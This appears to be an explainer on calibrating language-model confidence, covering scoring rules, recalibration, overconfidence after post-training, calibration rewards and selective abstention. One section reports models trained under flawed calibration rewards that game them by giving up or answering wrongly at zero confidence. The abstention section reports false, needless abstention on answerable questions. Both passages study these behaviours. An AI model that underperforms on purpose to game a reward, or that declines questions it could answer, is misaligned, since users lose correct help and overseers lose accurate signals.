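The second part is fixed, and the first is zero only when p equals q. When the true probability is 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, which is D's score, and stating 95% gives 0.2725, which is A's.

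A small change to the rule can remove this property. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome instead of its square. At a true probability of 70%, the average penalty would be 0.42 for stating 70% but only 0.30 for stating 100%, so exaggerating would improve the score. Dimitriadis and colleagues also give an example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, which counts how often confidence is on the wrong side of 50%. Under that rule, A, C and D would all score 0.30, since all their confidence figures are above 50%.

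ECE isn't a proper scoring rule. If C stated 70% confidence in every answer, it would become identical to D. Its ECE would improve from 0.002 to 0, but its Brier score would worsen from 0.168 to 0.21.

ECE can give honest forecasts a worse score than dishonest ones. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) calls a calibration measure truthful if it gives forecasters who know the real probabilities an incentive to state them. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows how ECE fails this test. Suppose a forecaster knows the exact chance of rain each day, and it is always a different number between one third and two thirds. If each distinct forecast is its own group, every group holds a single day on which it either rained or didn't, so the gap between forecast and outcome is always at least one third. A forecaster who says 50% every day has one large group, and its gap shrinks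 toward zero as the days add up. Wide bins reduce this problem but, as the previous section showed, they also hide errors that cancel.

The same paper found that always stating the overall frequency scored at least as well as honest forecasting on every calibration measure known at the time, including smoothed ones. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) offers a corrected version of ECE under which honest forecasting scores best. That would remove the incentive to blur informative forecasts, but the corrected version still wouldn't measure discrimination, because D really is calibrated.

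Training with a proper score doesn't guarantee good discrimination in practice, either. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* trained a model with a reward that included the Brier score, and ECE fell but AUROC did not rise.

### Correcting the numbers

Recalibration changes a model's confidence figures without retraining the model. Someone collects answers whose correctness is known, fits a function that converts the original figures into more accurate ones, and applies that function to new answers.

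Temperature scaling fits a single number, the temperature T. Applied to a single stated confidence, it raises the odds (the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong) to the power 1/T. A temperature above 1 pulls confidence toward 50%, and one below 1 pushes it toward 0% or 100%. System A's 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. A temperature of about 3.5 reduces these to 2.33 to 1, or 70%. This turns A into D, lowering ECE from 0.25 to 0 but leaving AUROC at 0.5. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found temperature scaling surprisingly effective on neural networks, often more effective than more complicated methods.

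Platt scaling multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a fitted slope and then adds a fitted offset. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the special case with no offset. The imaginary system that states 90% on its wrong answers needs the offset, because temperature scaling can't move a confidence from above 50% to below it, and those answers would always look more likely right than wrong. Platt scaling with a slope of 3.8 and an offset of −13 leaves the 99% answers at about 99% and moves the 90% answers to about 1%.

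Isotonic regression requires only that the corrected confidence never fall as the original confidence rises, and it assumes no particular formula. Suppose a model gives 20 answers at each of three confidence levels, 60%, 70% and 80%, and gets 12, 10 and 17 right. The shares are 60%, 50% and 85%. The second is lower than the first, so the method merges those two groups and gives both 55%, which is 22 out of 40. The 80% answers become 85%. Dimitriadis and colleagues use the same procedure to choose the bins in a reliability diagram, so nobody has to pick them by hand.

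Temperature scaling of a single confidence and Platt scaling with a positive slope are both strictly increasing functions, meaning that a higher input always gives a higher output. They therefore keep answers in the same order of confidence and preserve ties. AUROC depends only on that order and those ties, so it doesn't change. The order in which a system would withhold its least confident answers also stays the same. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) confirmed this for stated confidence, finding that temperature scaling didn't change the error rate at any level of coverage.

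Isotonic regression is an exception because it can create ties, as in the example above, and these can shift AUROC a little. Temperature scaling can also change the order when it acts on the probabilities of all the answer options, as *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) points out. Suppose a model gives its chosen option 64% on one question and splits the rest evenly among three others. On a second question, it gives its choice 60% and the only other option 40%. At a temperature of 2, the first confidence falls to 43% and the second only to 55%, so their order reverses. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes such reversals as rare in practice.

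A correction can also change the ranking if it uses information that the confidence figure leaves out. The earlier model states 70% confidence on every question but gets 90% of geography questions and 50% of tax questions right. Correcting each subject separately would change the stated confidence to 90% for geography and 50% for tax. On an equal mix of the two, AUROC would rise from 0.5 to 0.74. Rescaling the original number couldn't have produced this improvement, because it depends on knowing the subject of each question.

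### Whether estimators trade one property for the other

Even if calibration and discrimination are separate, one method might do well on both. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tested more than ten methods to see whether any did. They collected 347,496 responses from six openly available reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They graded multiple-choice answers by string matching and open-ended answers with another language model. They trained the methods that needed it on questions from ten datasets, then tested on six others covering mathematics, finance, medicine, law and general reasoning.

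The methods ranged from asking the model for its confidence to training small networks on its internal activity or on the text of its response. These are some of the averages across models and datasets:

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.279 | 0.603 | 0.307 |
| Simple graph network on internal activity (GNN-SB-GCN) | 0.150 | 0.653 | 0.216 |
| More complex graph network (GNN-SR-Transformer) | 0.175 | 0.656 | 0.208 |
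| Classifier that takes the whole response as text (ETTIN) | 0.160 | 0.672 | 0.217 |
| The same classifier with a layer for the response's structure (ETTIN-HGA) | 0.148 | 0.670 | 0.211 |

Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that there is a persistent trade-off between AUROC and ECE, since the method with the best AUROC did not have the best ECE. The evidence for this is thin among the leading methods. ETTIN-HGA had the best ECE, and its AUROC was only 0.002 below the best, a much smaller difference than the standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04 between models. Choosing ETTIN-HGA for its ECE would therefore sacrifice almost no AUROC. The low AUROC of every method is more worrying. None got above 0.672, so even the best one ranked a wrong answer above a right one about a third of the time.

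Their preliminary experiments gave a clearer sign of tension between discrimination and calibration. When they chose training settings by AUROC alone, the resulting estimators were often very badly calibrated, so they switched to a combined score that gave AUROC 60% of the weight and calibration 40%. The poor calibration is unsurprising, because AUROC ignores the scale of the confidence scores. A strictly increasing correction could fix the scores without changing their order, so good discrimination need not make calibration worse.

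That repair requires graded answers to similar questions, and it achieves little if confidence is barely related to correctness. On one set of medical exam questions, nearly all the methods produced almost flat reliability curves, meaning that high-confidence answers were right about as often as low-confidence ones. Correcting a flat curve gives every answer nearly the same confidence, as in system D.

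### What recalibration left unchanged in African languages

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, November 2026) measured how this limit affects a model that passes its doubtful questions to a human. In the main test, seven openly available models answered 500 multiple-choice questions in English and in translations into 16 African languages. Each model's confidence was taken from the token probabilities of the option letters. AUROC averaged 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages.

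Grimbly then measured what share of the African-language questions each model could answer without exceeding its own error rate on the full English test. Each model answers the questions it is most confident about first and leaves the rest to a human. Across the seven models, that share was only 7.6%, with a 95% interval from 5.1% to 10.4%.

Low accuracy explains part of the shortfall. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, got 69% of questions right in English and 34% in the African languages. If its confidence had ranked every right answer above every wrong one, it could have answered about 49% of the African-language questions, 34% correctly and 15% incorrectly, before its error rate passed the 31% it had in English. Its actual coverage was about 5%. Averaged over all seven models, a perfect ranking would have allowed 50.8% coverage, so poor accuracy and poor ranking each account for about half of the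 lost coverage.

Platt scaling, fitted separately for each model and language on half of the questions, lowered the average ECE, the usual measure of calibration, from 0.43 to about 0.05 in the African languages on the other half. But coverage at the English error rate stayed at 7.5% on those questions. The ECE of stated confidence also fell, to 0.04, while its AUROC stayed close to chance.

The models were heavily overconfident before the correction. Afterward, users could at least have seen that most answers were probably wrong. But the correction did not improve the models' ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Reporting only ECE would have made the correction look like a nearly complete fix.

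The comparison between languages needs more caution because AUROC, like calibration, depends on the mix of questions. It tends to be higher when a test contains both easy and hard questions. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, AUROC was just 0.54. When Grimbly kept a subset of hard English questions that matched the accuracy in the African languages, the gap between the languages almost disappeared. When the comparison instead used questions of equal difficulty in English, 54% to 91% of the gap remained, depending on the method. The models were still less accurate in the African languages at almost every level of difficulty, so the results don't show whether their confidence is weaker there or the questions are simply harder for them. The coverage figures also rely on a cutoff chosen in hindsight on the same answers, but in a real deployment it would have to be chosen in advance.

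### Which measure to use

The right measure depends on how someone plans to use the confidence. If they have time to check only some of the answers, they need a measure of discrimination, usually AUROC. Checking the 20 least confident answers from C would catch about nine errors on average. D's confidence doesn't help them choose which answers to check, so checking 20 would catch about six on average.

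Someone who weighs the harm of a mistake against the effort of checking needs the stated confidence to match the probability that the answer is right. Expected calibration error (ECE) or the miscalibration component of the Brier score measures how closely they match. The full Brier score is better for choosing between two sources of confidence for the same answers, provided its components are also reported, because a poor score may come from an error of scale that recalibration could fix.

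If an organization lets a model answer on its own only while its error rate stays below a fixed limit, it should measure coverage at that limit, meaning the share of questions the model can answer without exceeding it. AUROC averages over every possible cutoff, so it can be acceptable even when confidence poorly separates right from wrong among the most confident answers, which are the only ones such a system would give.

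## Accurate models whose stated confidence is too high

System A gets 70 of 100 questions right and states 95% confidence in every answer. Many real models are overconfident in the same way, and some have become more accurate without becoming better calibrated. The training that turns a language model into a useful assistant seems to be part of the reason.

### GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning

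Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers adapt the resulting base model to follow instructions and hold conversations. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses and training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

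OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave an early sign that post-training can harm calibration. The base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated, but they became less so after reinforcement learning. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exam questions OpenAI tried, so exam scores alone would not have revealed the change.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found a similar pattern in three versions of Mistral-7B, an openly available model: the base model, a second trained to imitate example responses, and a third then trained to favor the better-rated of two responses. Only the third was badly miscalibrated. The paper's explanation is that pretraining and imitation both use a proper scoring rule, which rewards accurate probabilities, while training on ratings does not.

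The chat format may also be partly responsible for overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that researchers had tested post-trained models only in that format, so they couldn't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the training. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, post-trained models are much more confident in an answer that appears as their own output than in the same answer supplied by the user. They add that RLHF can make a model shift its confidence toward whatever the user believes, and that most tests encourage guessing because "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer.

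### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) contains 2,500 very difficult questions from dozens of subjects, with short or multiple-choice answers. It has reported calibration error alongside accuracy since its launch in January 2025. Every model tested in the paper had low accuracy and a calibration error above 70%. This is a root-mean-square error, which squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root. Large gaps therefore count for more than they do in ECE.

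Part of that error probably comes from how they chose the questions. They tested each candidate question on leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers at 80% confidence, of which 800 are right. Removing the questions it got right leaves 200 wrong answers, all at 80% confidence, so its calibration error rises from zero to 80 percentage points. The effect should be weaker for models that weren't used to select the questions, but it may persist because models often make the same mistakes.

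Faulty questions have a similar effect, because a confident right answer counts as a confident error if the answer key is wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked and revised the exam and tested models on both versions. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 40.4% on the original version and 48.2% on the revised one, while its calibration error fell from 56% to 49%. On only the questions that had been changed, its accuracy rose from 19% to 49% and its calibration error fell from 74% to 45%. In both comparisons the error fell by about as much as accuracy rose, which suggests that the model's confidence hardly changed. These figures don't cover the newer models Google has since released.

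Even if the questions had no faults, a model with a low calibration error could still give false answers often. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes this point about the exam with two extreme cases. A model that states 0% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of zero if all its answers are wrong, and 100% if they are all right.

### The LifeEval study

A test made only of very difficult questions can't show how confidence changes with difficulty. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) compared easy and hard questions in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study (they published their analysis plan in advance). They tested five reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six ordinary chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3. The models stated their confidence on six sets of questions, covering general knowledge,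 science, logic puzzles from a law school admission test, reading comprehension, false answers and lifespans.

Across all the question sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, but the gap varied widely between sets. Most models were underconfident on the science and reading questions, where they were nearly always right. On the logic puzzles, their average accuracy was 58.6%, and several were severely overconfident. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, got 42% of the puzzles right with a mean confidence of 81%. The exact figures for the puzzles are uncertain because only 86 remained after the researchers dropped those that at least one model failed to answer in a usable form.

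Logic puzzles differ from science questions in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also wrote a test that changes only the difficulty. In LifeEval, the prompt gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For a 25-year-old man, a guess is unlikely to be within one year of the truth but fairly likely to be within 20. US life tables give the real probability of success for every guess, so each stated probability can be checked against an exact figure.

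The models were much too confident on the hardest version of the task and somewhat underconfident on the easiest. Their stated confidence averaged 34.2% when the guess had to be within one year, but the real probability of being right was 9.6%. When the guess could be up to 20 years out, the real probability was 92.0%, compared with a stated confidence of 80.5%.

Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. It arises when confidence changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder. A model that stated 80% on everything would be overconfident by 20 points on a test where it got 60% right, and underconfident by 15 points on a test where it got 95% right. Whether a model looks overconfident overall therefore depends partly on the test's difficulty. The average gap of nine points in this study might have been larger or smaller with other questions.

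On LifeEval, Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly responded to difficulty. Its overconfidence rose by almost exactly one point for every one-point drop in the best possible chance of success. The average rise was 0.73 points for chat models and 0.17 for reasoning models.

LifeEval also separates accuracy from calibration unusually clearly. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Type | Mean probability of success | Mean confidence | ECE |
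|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.124 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 |

The models' guesses were almost equally good, but Claude Haiku 3's calibration error was more than ten times Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The scores were similar partly because even the best possible guesses would succeed only 56.8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro is therefore also an example of low accuracy with good calibration. It was wrong nearly half the time, mostly because nobody can reliably predict a stranger's death to within a few years, and its confidence was correspondingly low.

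### What reasoning changed

The reasoning models had an average expected calibration error of 0.037 on LifeEval, against 0.150 for the chat models. Their stated confidence also correlated much more strongly with the real probability of success (0.94 against 0.48). Multiples of five made up 61% of their confidence figures, compared with 91% for the chat models.

Some of this advantage may come from memory, because the life tables are public and were probably in the training data. Michael and colleagues used a language model to check the written reasoning for signs of this. It found strong evidence that the model was using specific figures from the tables in about 71% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of those from o3, and hardly any from the two Claude reasoning models. On answers with no sign of memorized figures, the Claude reasoning models had ECEs of 0.037 and 0.071,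 compared with 0.084 to 0.270 for the chat models. Reasoning therefore probably helps on this task, though the lead over the best chat model is small and the ECEs for different models cover different questions.

Reasoning did not reliably correct overconfidence on other tasks. In one set, the prompt presented an answer as the model's own earlier answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. About half of these answers were deliberately false. Claude Sonnet 4 stated 96% confidence on average when 52% of the answers were true, the worst calibration of the 11 models on that set. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 stated 60% on average. The wording of the prompt may have contributed to the overconfidence, since models tend to be more confident in answers they take to be their own.

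### When accuracy rises and calibration does not

Accuracy and calibration can improve together. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 96%, 93% of them were right. For GPT-3.5, only 55% of answers with a similar probability were right. The paper suggested that calibration might improve as models grow.

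Michael and colleagues report less encouraging results for two later OpenAI models, the chat model GPT-4o, released in 2024, and the reasoning model o3, released in 2025.

| Question set | Accuracy, GPT-4o | Accuracy, o3 | Confidence, GPT-4o | Confidence, o3 | ECE, GPT-4o | ECE, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 85% | 86% | 93% | 83% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Logic puzzles | 36% | 97% | 86% | 82% | 0.50 | 0.15 |
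| Science | 97% | 98% | 92% | 83% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Reading | 93% | 98% | 79% | 76% | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The newer model was more accurate on all four sets but better calibrated on only two. On the science and reading questions, its calibration got worse because it became more underconfident. On the logic puzzles, its accuracy rose by about 60 points while its confidence barely moved, so most of the improvement in calibration came from getting more answers right.

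Larger models aren't necessarily better calibrated either. On LifeEval, the version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) had a higher success rate than the version with 8 billion, at 53.5% against 48.4%. But its mean confidence was 12 points higher, and its calibration was worse, with an ECE of 0.185 against 0.142. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that even base models with a billion parameters or fewer were remarkably well calibrated. Models that small lack much of the knowledge of larger ones, but their confidence can still match how often they are right.

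### A reward for accurate confidence

Recalibration can correct overconfidence after training. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) applied it to GPT-5-mini on texts rated for emotion. On one rating scale, Platt scaling reduced the ECE of the model's stated confidence from 0.624 to 0.005, but temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.351. Judging by these figures, the model was probably right about 15% of the time, and temperature scaling cannot lower a confidence from above 50% to below 50%.

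Neither kind of scaling improves discrimination. Training the model to state better confidence figures could in principle improve both calibration and discrimination. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tried this with reinforcement learning in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model writes an answer, the training program gives the answer a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. For reasoning models, the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a well-founded right answer, whatever confidence the model states.

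Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence q. It then subtracts a squared error from the usual reward:

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the squared term is the same as in the Brier score. A right answer earns 0.9975 at 95% confidence and 0.84 at 60%. A wrong answer loses 0.9025 at 95% confidence but only 0.36 at 60%.

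To see why honest confidence maximizes this reward, let p be the probability that the answer is right. The answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² with probability p and −q² with probability 1 − p. The expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The model controls q, and its expected reward is highest when q equals p. Any other q, whether too high or too low, lowers the expected reward by (q − p)². When q equals p, the expected reward is p², which grows with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, while stating 95%, as system A does, earns 0.4275.

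The proof shows which behavior earns the most reward, but training may not produce that behavior. Damani and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small, openly available base model. They trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create real uncertainty. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

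| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Accuracy on other sets | ECE on other sets | AUROC on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
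| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The correctness reward made the model much more accurate on HotpotQA, but its confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 63%, its ECE 0.37 and its AUROC 0.50, which is what we would see if it stated 100% confidence in every answer. On the other question sets, accuracy hardly changed and calibration got worse. RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error there.

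It also improved discrimination, unlike the Brier-based training described in the previous section. The improvement was smaller when Damani and colleagues trained on math problems instead. RLCR matched the accuracy of the correctness reward, 72.7% against 72.9%, and reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. A separate classifier had the same ECE and a better AUROC, 0.78 against 0.67, but it requires training and running another large model.

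Some of the benefit came from the written analysis of uncertainty. Leaving it out when testing the HotpotQA model raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.09, though it also cut the length of the responses by more than half. The reward mattered far more than the instruction to reflect, since adding the same analysis to the model trained only on correctness lowered ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

On unfamiliar questions, RLCR's ECE of 0.21 was still nearly as high as system A's 0.25. On different runs, the model also sometimes gave contradictory answers to the same question with high confidence. Researchers are still extending the approach. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, starts from the same reward and also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

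### Rewards that a model can game

The balance between correctness and calibration in the reward matters a great deal. If the reward were the negative Brier score alone, an answer with a 70% chance of being right, given with an honest 70% confidence, would earn −0.21 on average. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated and earn 0, the best possible score, so the model could maximize its reward by always doing this.

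In July 2026, Tan, Lin and colleagues worked out which rewards allow this in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. Their rewards depend on the model's stated confidence, with one function for right answers and another for wrong ones. Honest confidence must maximize the expected reward, and the expected reward for honest confidence must never fall as the chance of being right rises. If it ever falls, the model can gain by replacing a difficult answer with one that is certain to be wrong.

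Doubling the weight of the squared term in RLCR is enough to break the rule. With honest confidence, the expected reward becomes p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is between 0 and 50%. An honest attempt at a question with a 30% chance of success then gets −0.12 on average, while answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence gets 0. With the original weight, the same attempt gets 0.09 on average, so it is better than answering "Unknown".

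Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with different rewards on a version of HotpotQA with some of the source texts removed. These are some of the results for questions at three levels of difficulty:

| Reward | If right | If wrong | Can a model game it? | Accuracy (easy / medium / hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | No | 62.7% / 42.5% / 21.0% |
| Correctness with squared error (as in RLCR) | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | No | 63.2% / 41.8% / 20.3% |
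| Correctness with doubled squared error | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | Yes | 53.0% / 23.2% / 9.6% |
| Correctness with logarithmic score | 1 + ln c | ln(1 − c) | Yes | 20.2% / 6.2% / 2.0% |
| Squared error only | −(1 − c)² | −c² | Yes | 0% / 0% / 0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. That fits the theory, since hard questions are the ones where giving up earns a higher expected reward than trying. The logarithmic score did more damage, as expected, because it makes giving up the better choice whenever the chance of success is below about 65%.

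Models don't always game a reward when they could. On one set of math problems, the model trained with the doubled penalty stayed almost as accurate as the one trained on correctness alone, but on another set its accuracy fell to practically zero. Tan and colleagues could not predict when gaming would occur, so it is safer to use a reward that creates no incentive for it.

Developers can also choose among the rewards that a model can't game according to which kind of error they want to discourage more. The squared error penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally. Another reward in the comparison gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. If the true probability is 70%, stating 90% instead lowers the average reward by 0.13, while stating 50% lowers it by 0.05. In most of the experiments, rewards that penalized overconfidence more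 produced more cautious models. That could suit a medical assistant, for which underconfidence is the safer error.

However, such a reward can reduce accuracy. The reward that most strongly discouraged overconfidence lowered accuracy on the easy questions of one math set from 53% to 33%, even though it did not favor wrong answers. A well-designed reward therefore does not ensure that training goes well. The experiments used only small models, with about two to four billion parameters.

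### Errors that a model makes consistently

RLCR worked much better on questions like those in its training than on others. A September 2026 study suggests a reason. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer trained ten small open models to predict, before answering, their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without written reasoning so that the task would test what they knew.

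They measured two properties of a model on each question. Its accuracy was the probability it gave to the correct option. Its output consistency was how strongly it concentrated its probability on any one option, on a scale from 0 for an even spread to 1 for complete certainty. Here is how the two compare for a question with four options, where A is correct:

| Probabilities for A, B, C and D | Accuracy | Output consistency |
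|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 97% | 0.88 |
| 1%, 97%, 1%, 1% | 1% | 0.88 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 25% | 0 |

Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). Afterward, the prediction that a probe read from the model's internal activity correlated at 0.73 with accuracy on topics left out of training. The comparison is somewhat uneven because only the first figure uses stated confidence, but the improvement appeared in every model and on every question set.

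How closely the predictions tracked accuracy depended on the questions. In arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy. In medicine, where the test topics were quite different from the training topics, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with its output consistency but only 0.81 with its accuracy.

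The difference between those correlations comes from the questions on which the model consistently chose a wrong option. Its accuracy on them was near zero, but the predictions were often high. The predictions never fell below 25%, the success rate of a random guess, even though the model did worse than that on many questions.

Yax and colleagues tested each model on the other subjects to check whether the subject itself caused the difference. The predictions of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on medical and academic ones. Across 38,581 test questions, predictions came closer to consistency and further from accuracy as the questions became less similar to those in training.

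Their explanation is that a model has no direct access to the truth. It can learn false claims from its training text as firmly as true ones, and both may produce the same internal signal. In the table above, the spread of probabilities does not distinguish the first row from the second. A model can learn that it is often wrong about a topic, but only from graded answers on that topic or a closely related one. On unfamiliar topics, the best sign that it is right is the consistency of its answers. Consistency is useful because a competent model is usually right when it is consistent, but it cannot reveal errors that the model makes every time.

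Confident errors are not rare. *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined models that refine a whole passage in repeated steps instead of writing it token by token. In 13.4% of the cases where the most common answer was wrong, the models had settled on it firmly both within and across runs. Nearly all of these wrong answers were the same in all 20 runs. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found only a weak correlation between a model's agreement with itself and the correctness of its majority answer, so a rule that accepted every high-agreement answer would still accept many wrong ones.

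Disturbing the model slightly may not expose these errors either. In *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, Okutomi (2026) gave GPT-4.1 mini 532 yes-or-no questions, and it answered 21% of them wrongly with at least 80% confidence. Okutomi then ran 40 of these wrongly answered questions, and 40 that it had answered correctly with high confidence, through three open models, adding small random changes to the numbers that represented the text. There was no clear difference between the two sets in how much the models' internal activity shifted. If confident errors were fragile, it should have shifted more on the questions that GPT-4.1 mini got wrong. This is limited evidence, because the open models may not have made the same errors.

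It is unclear how far the findings on self-prediction apply to leading models, because Yax and colleagues tested small models on multiple-choice questions, without the written reasoning that seemed to help calibration in LifeEval and RLCR. A model that works through a problem may find a contradiction that it would have missed by answering directly. But if its reasoning starts from the same false belief every time, checking its answer against an outside source is more likely to reveal the error than asking again how confident it is.

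## What abstaining costs in correct answers withheld

In selective prediction, a system abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold. C. K. Chow formalized the trade-off between errors and abstentions in 1970. Withholding doubtful answers prevents errors, but some of those answers would have been right. By abstaining, system B makes 28 fewer errors than system A but also withholds 32 right answers.

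In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied this approach to deep neural networks, which include language models. They describe a selective system as a pair of functions, one that produces an answer and one that determines whether to give it. They judge the pair by its coverage and selective risk, which for B are 40% and 5%.

### The risk–coverage curve

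Lowering the threshold traces a risk–coverage curve, with coverage on the horizontal axis and the error rate among given answers on the vertical axis. With a threshold of 90%, system C gives only its 40 confident answers, and 5% of them are wrong. With a threshold of 50%, it gives all 100, and 30% are wrong. For coverage between these two levels, C would have to pick at random from the 60 answers that share a confidence of 53%. Including 30 of them would add about 14 errors, for a total of 16 in 70 answers, or 23%. The curve is flat at 5% up to 40% coverage, then climbs steeply and levels off toward 30%.

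The area under the curve is the average error rate across all levels of coverage, so lower is better. It is about 0.15 for C and 0.30 for A and D. The confidence of A and D never varies, so their answers can only be dropped at random, which leaves the error rate at 30%. Even a perfect ranking of the same answers would have an area of 0.05, since some errors must be included once coverage passes 70%. The area reflects accuracy as well as discrimination. A model that got 90% of questions right but had the same confidence in every answer would have an area of 0.10, better than C's, even though its confidence would be useless for choosing what to withhold.

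An organization has to choose one point on the curve. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes doing this either by limiting the error rate and maximizing coverage, or by setting a minimum coverage and minimizing the error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv took the first approach. Their method uses examples with known answers to search for a threshold at which even a pessimistic estimate of the error rate stays below the limit. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, their classifier was wrong about 6.5% of the time when it labeled every image. With a 1% limit on errors, it could label 79% of them.

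### Caution and needless abstention

A system that always abstains makes no errors, but it also helps no one. How often a system abstains measures its caution, and caution is of little use if the system abstains on the wrong questions. If B abstained on 60 questions chosen at random, it would get 28 of its 40 answers right instead of 38.

Calibration also doesn't ensure that a system abstains on the questions it would get wrong. System D is perfectly calibrated, with 70% confidence in every answer, but a threshold of 75% would withhold all its answers and a threshold of 65% would let through all 30 errors.

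An abstention is justified if the question has no answer or the model would have answered it incorrectly, and needless if the model would have answered correctly. To measure abstention on unanswerable questions, researchers build a test that mixes them with answerable ones. Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, and abstention precision is the share of its abstentions that fall on such questions.

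In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) count false commitment (answering an unanswerable question) separately from false abstention (declining an answerable one). They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, comparing each model's tendency to begin an answer with its tendency to begin an abstention. By this measure, the models falsely abstained on 32% of answerable questions and falsely committed on 30% of unanswerable ones. Raising or lowering the threshold for answering would have reduced one mistake only by increasing the other.

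A model may not know the answer to an answerable question. To count needless abstentions, researchers must therefore also have the model answer the same questions without the option to abstain. Of model B's 60 abstentions, 32 were needless because it answered those questions correctly when it could not abstain. These abstentions removed 46% of the correct answers it could have given.

### Why the cost depends on discrimination

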